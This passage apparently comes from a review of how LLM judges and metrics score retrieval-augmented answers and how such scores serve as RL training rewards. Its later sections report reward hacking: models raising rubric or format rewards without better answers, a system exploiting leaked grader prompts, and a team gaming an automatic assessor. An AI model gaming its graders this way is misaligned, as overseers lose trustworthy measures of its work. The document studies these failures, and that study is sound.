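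Tau across submissions was lower, at 0.727, against nuggets that people wrote from scratch. That comparison covered 20 questions instead of 36. The smaller sample explains only part of the drop, because tau was 0.826 on a 20-question subset of the edited lists. The assessors who edited GPT-4o's drafts may have stayed close to them, which would make GPT-4o's scores look more accurate than they were.

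GPT-4o was stricter than human assessors on nuggets, marking 27% of the edited ones as fully stated, while the assessors marked 36%. It was more lenient on citations, rating them as full or partial support far more often than the assessors did.

In 2025 the nugget graders were too generous instead. Upadhyay and colleagues published scores for 20 submissions at four levels of automation, and GPT-4.1 gave every submission a higher strict vital recall than the assessors did on the same edited nuggets. The table shows a system from North Carolina State University at all four levels. The tau values, calculated from the published two-decimal scores, compare each level with the manual ranking, first for all 20 submissions and then for the top ten in that ranking.

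| Nuggets | Grader | The system's score | Tau, all 20 | Tau, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by people | People | 0.37 | | |
| Edited by people | GPT-4.1 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Automatic, from documents that people judged relevant | GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Automatic, from documents that models judged relevant | GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Upadhyay and colleagues report that automatic grading on edited nuggets followed the manual scores most closely and full automation least closely. The rounded scores suggest that most of the difference is in the scores for individual requests, since all three levels of automation rank the 20 submissions about equally well. But both levels with automatic nuggets rank the best ten submissions noticeably less well. Full automation comes closest to the manual score of 0.37, but probably because lenient grading and a harder nugget list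 offset each other.

Labels on single documents were much less reliable. Teams and organisers submitted automatic labels that rated each passage from 0 to 4 by how much of the request it covered. The best submissions matched the assessors in 30% to 34% of cases, and the highest kappa was 0.21. Some matched in 32% of cases but had a kappa of 0 or 0.01, which is no better than chance. Exact matching on five grades is a harsh test because it penalises a 3 in place of a 4 as much as a 0. Combined labels from several models still ranked the search systems much as people's labels did, with the same two systems on top.

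GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored nearly every submission higher on support than the assessors did. The best one got 0.84 from the assessors and 0.95 from the model. The overall ranking stayed similar, and Upadhyay and colleagues call the model a reliable surrogate at that level. But one multi-agent system from Johns Hopkins University rose from 17th place to sixth, because its weighted recall was 0.48 when people scored it and 0.79 when the model did.

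Agreement was weaker in RAGTIME, where Auto-ARGUE ran on the older Llama 3 70B. Its tau with human scores was 0.66 for sentence support, 0.55 for nugget coverage and 0.62 for F1. Lawrie and colleagues also computed a version of tau that penalises swapping two systems less when their scores are close. It was lower still, at 0.50 for F1, so some of the swaps were between systems whose scores weren't close.

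### How close judges come on long answers

TREC compares many systems of varying quality, which makes them easier to rank. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) instead collects pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart. It has 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese, taken from Reddit and from Chinese examinations. Human answers in a pair had similar votes or marks, and model answers came from two older models of similar ability. Annotators saw a reference answer, listed its key points, and chose the response that covered more of them or called a tie.

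Fan and colleagues tested 17 automatic methods, and three more people with doctorates did the same task. The table shows the share of comparisons in which each agreed with the annotators, averaged over the two languages.

| Scorer | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| People | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| BERTScore | 53.3% |
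| ROUGE-1 | 52.6% |
| Answer length alone | 47.7% |

ROUGE-1 scored only five points higher than a rule that looks only at length. A larger judge model wasn't necessarily better, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57.1%, below the smaller version. Judge models also rarely rated two answers as equally good. When the annotators had called a tie, the best judge model agreed in 9.2% of English cases and 14.6% of Chinese ones. In the two judge models that Fan and colleagues examined closely, most errors came from misidentifying key points or failing to penalise irrelevant and incorrect material.

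These figures understate how well judges do on ordinary pairs, because Fan and colleagues chose close ones. On the older comparisons by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with experts 68.9% of the time and Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model 74.2%. But developers choosing between two versions of one system usually face close pairs, so LFQA-E is the more realistic test for them. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so current judges may agree with experts more often.

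Xian and colleagues used 2,079 human-graded answers to show that ROUGE-L and BERTScore fail on open-ended questions. They also compared language models from three companies as judges. On ASQA, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.42 for GPT-4o, 0.33 for Claude 3.5 and 0.32 for Gemini 2.0. Searching for the listed short answers did about as well as the best judge, at 0.41. More detailed grading instructions raised GPT-4o's correlation to 0.55, a bigger gain than switching between the three models.

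Xian and colleagues tried nine arrangements of the same four prompt parts (task, data, output format and scoring criteria). Leaving out the criteria, the data or the task description mostly reduced agreement with human judgement, but the best order varied with the model that had written the answers.

### Length, family, position and settings

Judge models tend to score long answers leniently. Xian and colleagues sorted answers into five groups by length and found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave fewer low scores as answers grew longer. On the open-ended questions, the judges' scores rose more steeply with length than people's scores did. Xian and colleagues state in their introduction that judge models have no significant length bias, but they report one in their results and conclusion. ROUGE-L and BERTScore showed the opposite bias, with scores falling as answers got longer. An evaluator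 can look for either bias by sorting the human-graded sample by length and checking whether the gap between automatic and human scores widens.

The judges also favoured their own answers. Xian and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 write answers and then compare them with those of seven other models. In one comparison, Gemini's win rate was 0.468 when Gemini judged, but 0.262 and 0.256 when the other two did. The three judges still ranked the models consistently, so Xian and colleagues recommend trusting rankings over scores and using several judges.

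Several judges help less if they make the same mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B regrade a sample of pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed. On pairs that the assessors had graded from scratch, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. The two models come from different companies, but both chose "partial support" for about half of the pairs. On LFQA-E, by contrast, judges often contradicted each other, and no two had a kappa above 0.43 on the English questions. When two judges disagree, there is good reason to ask a person, but a second judge's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right.

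Shared mistakes are most dangerous when the judge makes the same ones as the system it grades. If both models learned in training that the Harbour Street bridge will reopen in July, a judge without the repair schedule will accept answer D. CRUCIBLE, an extreme case of a system matched to its judge, scored nearly full marks once it had the grader's prompts and nugget list. Using a judge from another model family and showing it the sources reduces the risk, but only human grades can show how much risk remains.

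Position bias applies to pairwise comparison, where a judge may favour an answer because it comes first or second. Xian and colleagues didn't test for it. To check for it, an evaluator only has to run every pair in both orders. If the judge's preference changes with the order in 20 of 100 pairs, those verdicts reflect the order rather than the answers, and it is fairer to count them as ties.

Even the judge's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, can change a result. When Xian and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge on WikiEval and raised its temperature from 0 to 0.3, GPT-4o's own answers dropped from fourth to sixth place among ten models. At 0.7 they rose to second. The scores were close and there were only 50 questions, so small changes in score were enough to reorder the models. In LFQA-E, setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to 0 cut its English accuracy from 59.6%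 to 2.7%. Random guessing among three options would do far better, so the model must have stopped giving usable verdicts.

### When people disagree

All of these tests use human grades as the standard, but people disagree with one another too. The annotators of LFQA-E had a kappa of about 0.65 after training, and the experts hired by Xu and colleagues agreed no more closely. A judge with a kappa of 0.5 against one person might be poor, or it might be nearly as good as a second person, so part of the sample needs two human graders. Pradeep and colleagues had only one set of human grades per answer, and they acknowledge that they can't compare the gap between GPT-4o and an assessor with the gap between two assessors.

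Thakur and colleagues had another person regrade support for 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed. This person sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing or ignoring the end of a sentence.

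Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can be a reliable alternative to human graders. The evidence is limited because one person did the regrading, and all the regraded pairs were in dispute. Still, it means that assessors' mistakes caused some of the 44% disagreement in the from-scratch grading.

### Whether models may replace human assessors

Researchers have argued about this mostly for relevance assessment, which means deciding which documents bear on a question. The outcome also affects answer scores, because nugget lists come from documents judged relevant. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) described a range of options, from fully manual to fully automatic judgement. In 2024 the RAG track's organisers reported a tau of 0.89 between manual and automatic rankings of search systems and concluded that automatic labels can replace manual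 ones for comparing systems.

The time they save is a strong argument for automatic scorers. NIST assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets by hand and about an hour to edit automatic drafts. In 2024, people fully judged 56 questions, while the automatic method covered all 301. The result also holds to some extent in Portuguese. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that model labels gave similar system rankings to human labels on three common measures, but not on two others.

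Clarke and Dietz (2024) examined the same data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* and disagreed. Their main statistical point is that weak systems inflate tau, because any method can tell a bad system from a good one. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. People had judged only 27 questions, and the published comparison had no error bars. The ranking was least reliable at the top, where researchers need it to be right to show that a new method beats the best existing one.

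The judge can also be exploited. A team at the University of Waterloo collected documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and submitted the resulting ranking, which came fifth by automatic assessment and 28th by manual assessment.

Then they simulated what would happen if every team did something similar in good faith. They re-sorted each system's results using the labels from UMBRELA, the track's automatic assessor, and scored the new rankings with both those labels and human ones. Tau between the two sets of scores fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and was −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human labels.

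In the simulation, re-sorting with UMBRELA's labels consistently improved the systems' scores from human judges as well, so the labels do carry information about relevance. Clarke and Dietz accept this but conclude that a model this good at judging is a strong search component. Once systems include it, it can no longer measure them independently.

Automatic scores are somewhat reliable for telling a good system from a poor one. Clarke and Dietz have the stronger argument when the top systems are close, and the drop in tau among the ten best submissions of 2025 supports them for nugget scores. Their objection also grows stronger as more developers build judge models into the systems being tested.

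As a compromise, people and models can share the grading. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a method that uses a small set of human grades to estimate how confident a model is in each verdict, so that people grade only the doubtful cases. This saves the most human time where the model is usually right, but it misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence. The same paper cites work in which researchers misled a model into rating an irrelevant document "perfectly relevant". People should therefore also grade a random sample of the confident verdicts.

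## Using answer scores as training rewards

Developers also use automatic scores as rewards when training models. A few scoring mistakes on a test make the published figure slightly wrong, but in training, the model learns to produce more of the answers that the scorer scores too highly.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from the results of its own attempts instead of from examples to copy. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, describe a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It works as follows:

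1. The model answers the same question several times, running its own searches each time.
2. A program scores each final answer. This score is the reward.
3. The program computes each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

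If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that question, even if every answer was wrong.

A full training run in this study uses about 20,000 questions with five attempts at each, so it needs about 100,000 scores. Exact match (EM) and token F1 provide these at no cost, and large sets of questions with short references already exist. Reinforcement learning had also produced large gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and string matching allowed a similar check in question answering.

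Search-R1, a 2025 method for training models to search as they reason, gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Its training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, according to *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025). ReSearch, also from 2025, uses token F1 as the reward, but gives 0.1 to a correctly formatted response whose answer shares no word with the reference. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites seven other 2025 systems trained on F1.

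### What the formulas reward

Suppose the four answers about the bridge were one group of attempts, scored against the short reference "cracked steel girders".

| Answer | EM reward | EM advantage | F1 reward | F1 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, brief) | 1 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +1.71 |
| B (correct, complete) | 0 | −0.58 | 0.19 | −0.71 |
| C (denies the cause) | 0 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −0.28 |
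| D (wrong month) | 0 | −0.58 | 0.19 | −0.71 |

Both rewards push the model towards A's three words. Under F1, training would discourage the complete answer more strongly than the one that denies the cause.

Without A, the group contains only full sentences, as it might early in training. EM gives every answer 0, so training changes nothing. F1 gives C an advantage of +1.41 and B and D −0.71 each, so training would make C, the false answer, more likely. The differences in reward are small, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them.

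Adding a word to an answer raises its expected F1 only if the word's chance of matching the reference is more than half the current F1. Every added word increases the combined length of the answer and the reference by one, but it increases the overlap only if it matches. If an answer already scores 0.8, the next word must have more than a 40% chance of matching, and few words of explanation would be that likely to. Once an answer contains the whole reference, any further word lowers the score.

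F1 does encourage one kind of extra word, a second guess. Suppose the reference is "June" and the model rates June and July as equally likely. Guessing one month earns 0.5 on average, while answering "June July" always earns 0.67. Under EM, naming both months earns nothing, so guessing one is better. Neither reward gives credit for expressing uncertainty.

Training results fit this analysis. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either EM or F1 as the reward. Over the first 250 steps, the mean answer length was 2.42 with EM and 2.85 with F1. They don't state the unit, but it is probably words or tokens. Their prompt also asked for answers without detailed explanations, so the reward wasn't the only reason the answers were short.

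A model rewarded only for its final answer can keep searching badly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with EM as the reward and found that it skipped searching, repeated a query or issued an invalid one in 23% of attempts. Those attempts produced an exact match 20% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest, though harder questions may explain part of the gap.

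To fix this, they trained in two stages, first rewarding the model when the retrieved text contained the reference and then rewarding exact matches. Flawed attempts fell to 7%, and accuracy improved on both model sizes they tested. But both rewards still depend on string matching. Retrieving a council notice that reports "cracks in two steel girders" would earn no search reward if the reference were "cracked steel girders".

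### Whether EM or F1 is the better reward

Jayadas and colleagues, mostly at Leiden University, compared EM, plain F1 and F1 with ReSearch's 0.1 minimum as rewards for training Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters. They trained it on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several linked facts, and let it search Wikipedia. They ran the training three times per reward, with different random seeds, then tested the models on 51,713 questions from seven datasets, six of which they had not used in training.

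Before training, the model had an average EM of 0.092. The best run, which used plain F1 as the reward, reached 0.352. The table compares the rewards over the first 180 steps, the longest stretch that all nine runs completed.

| Reward | EM, seed 42 | EM, seed 43 | EM, seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a 0.1 minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Plain F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
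| EM | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

Models trained with EM as the reward scored worst, even when evaluated on EM. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the reward was too sparse. At the start of training, fewer than 5% of attempts matched exactly. If each attempt had an independent 4.6% chance of matching, 79% of groups of five would contain no match and would give the model nothing to learn from. The true share was probably higher, because attempts at the same question tend to fail together. F1 can still separate attempts that don't match exactly by how much they overlap with the reference answer.

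They didn't record the spread of rewards within groups, so this remains a hypothesis. They did observe that the EM-trained models often failed to finish. On questions that need several facts, 22.8% of these models' attempts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for models trained with plain F1 and 5.0% for those trained with F1 with the minimum. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the EM-trained models were slightly more accurate than the others.

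The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. If the reward made no difference, EM would still come last on all three seeds by chance one time in 27. When the runs were trained to their full length, EM came last on only two of the three seeds. The researchers also picked each run's best version using the same questions they reported scores on, which inflates every score.

Xu and colleagues found the opposite with larger models. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached an average EM of 0.422 when trained on EM and 0.391 when trained on F1, and the EM-trained model also had the higher F1 (0.496 against 0.471). The F1-trained model's score dropped sharply at times during training because the model stopped giving answers, but its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable.

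The paper's explanation is that a missing answer and a wrong one both earn 0, so the model had no reason to attempt an answer it expected to get wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because EM also gives both of them 0 and training with it was more stable. The fix was to subtract 0.1 from the reward if the model didn't search and another 0.1 if it didn't answer. The F1 reward with these penalties gave the best results, with an EM of 0.429 and an F1 of 0.525.

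The Leiden study also used plain F1 without such protection, but its model didn't stop answering. The two studies used different models and training algorithms, and nobody has shown what causes the collapse. Jayadas and colleagues cite a third comparison, by the developers of R1-Searcher, in which F1 outperformed EM for a model with 7 billion parameters. On this evidence, F1 is probably the better starting point if developers monitor the share of questions the model answers.

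A judge model may be better than exact match or F1, since it can accept a paraphrase and reject a wrong date. Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with verdicts from a small Gemini model and found that the trained model answered more questions correctly. With three further changes to training and testing, accuracy on 1,176 questions rose from 61.4% to 71.1%.

A larger Gemini model graded that test, so the two judges could have made the same mistakes. Wan and colleagues also trained with a small GPT-5 model as the judge and saw no clear difference, which makes this less of a concern. However, all their questions had short answers, and they note that rewards for questions with many valid answers are much harder to design.

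### What carries over to paragraphs

Exact match can't work as a reward for paragraphs, because every answer in almost every group would score 0. F1 against a short reference would teach the model to stop writing paragraphs, and F1 against a long one would favour D over B. A separate question is whether a model trained on short answers can still write good long ones when asked.

Upadhyay and colleagues report that e5_monot5_searchR1, a submission to the 2025 TREC RAG track, had a strict vital recall of 0.09 when people graded the answers. This was the second lowest of 20 submissions, and the best had 0.39. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald confirm in *Processing Queries with Complex Information Needs* that their submission used Search-R1 itself, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, with the prompt changed to encourage paragraph-length answers.

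The result is weak evidence that training on short answers did lasting damage. The same team's other submission scored 0.22 with the same search system. In that submission, GPT-4o mini split each request into smaller questions, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered them and merged the answers. It averaged 9.71 searches per request, compared with 3.82 for Search-R1, and its answers tended to be longer.

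Tian and colleagues think that Search-R1 missed parts of the requests because it searched less. The two submissions also used different models, so the reward is only one of several possible causes. A fairer test would give the same prompt and search system to Qwen 2.5 without the Search-R1 training.

However, when Zhang and colleagues trained two models on questions with short answers, rewarding only a correct final answer, both scored slightly higher on the long reports of DeepResearch Bench. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33.81 to 34.79, and the 30-billion-parameter model's from 37.51 to 39.30. Two differences from Search-R1 may matter. A judge model decided whether the answer was correct, so wording didn't count, and the models wrote a cited explanation as well as the answer.

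### Rubrics and citations as rewards

A reward can also be the share of a rubric's criteria that an answer meets. If the GAMUT scores from the section on required facts were used as rewards, the four bridge answers would have advantages of +0.97 for B, +0.65 for A, 0 for D and −1.62 for C. Training would then favour the complete answer and strongly discourage the one that denies the cause.

Zhang and colleagues built a rubric reward for search agents because rewarding only the final answer encouraged shortcuts. An agent could find the answer from the last clue in a question and ignore the others. They have a language model break each training question into single facts, on average about ten for the questions they examined, some involving people or things that the agent must identify. A fact counts only if it passes three checks:

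1. The response names everything the fact refers to.
2. The pages that the response cites support the fact.
3. A chain of other supported facts connects it to the final answer.

The rubric score is the share of facts that pass, divided by the best share in the group. The reward combines it with correctness:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × rubric score

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer gets a reward of zero no matter how well it cites its sources. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find, and scores on DeepResearch Bench.

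| Training | BrowseComp, 4 billion | Reports, 4 billion | BrowseComp, 30 billion | Reports, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 14.1 | 33.81 | 20.5 | 37.51 |
| Reward for the correct answer only | 14.7 | 34.79 | 18.9 | 39.30 |
| Correct answer and rubric | 17.5 | 37.51 | 24.8 | 41.99 |

The rubric reward raised both models' report scores by about three points, although neither had trained on reports. The larger model's reports also became more readable, which the rubric didn't cover. On BrowseComp, rewarding only the answer made the larger model worse than it was before RL. On a sample of those questions, the answer-only version cited 3.5 pages, down from 3.8 before RL, while the rubric-trained version cited 4.3.

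This rubric depends on the training questions having been built as chains of facts that lead to one short answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit open-ended questions, where some requirements are unstated. The bridge question is one of these, because its wording doesn't show that the resident also wants a date.

Other researchers revise the rubric during training by comparing several of the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues cite DR Tulu (2025), a system for writing research reports, as one example. This should make it harder for a model to keep raising its reward with the same trick, because new criteria can target whatever its recent answers get wrong. But rewards from different stages of training then measure different things, so a rising average doesn't by itself show progress.

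### Learning to please the grader

A model can raise its rubric score without improving its answers. Zhang and colleagues showed this by removing the check that connects each fact to the final answer. The model learned to find things that met individual criteria but were unrelated to the question, and BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5 to 15.1. Giving rubric credit to wrong answers as well lowered it to 13.3, below the model's score before RL. They also limit the reward to 20 cited pages so that an agent can't increase its reward by citing everything it finds.

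The 0.1 minimum for well-formatted answers had a milder effect in the Leiden study. On one seed, the model trained with it had the highest peak reward of the three (0.358) but the lowest peak exact-match rate in training (20.5%), so comparing only reward curves would have led to choosing the wrong model.

Training can also reinforce a habit that has little to do with the score. With a prompt that required explicit reasoning, one of Xu and colleagues' models wrote more and more marked reasoning passages until its performance collapsed. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of these passages correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with about zero in a stable run. Switching to a prompt that went straight to searching and answering raised average EM from 0.403 to 0.422.

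Judge models add another risk, because training gives a model thousands of chances to find answers that its judge wrongly accepts. CRUCIBLE saw the judge's instructions in the tests with leaked prompts. A model in training never sees them, but it might learn some of the same tricks by trial and error.

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge by hand and found that 95.1% of its verdicts on 164 criteria were accurate. But the ten responses they checked came from the model before RL could teach it to exploit the judge's mistakes. Checking responses from the end of training would be a better test, and repeating the check during training would show when the judge and human graders begin to disagree. The final test should also use a different judge, as theirs did: DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied the rewards, while GPT-5 graded the short answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports.
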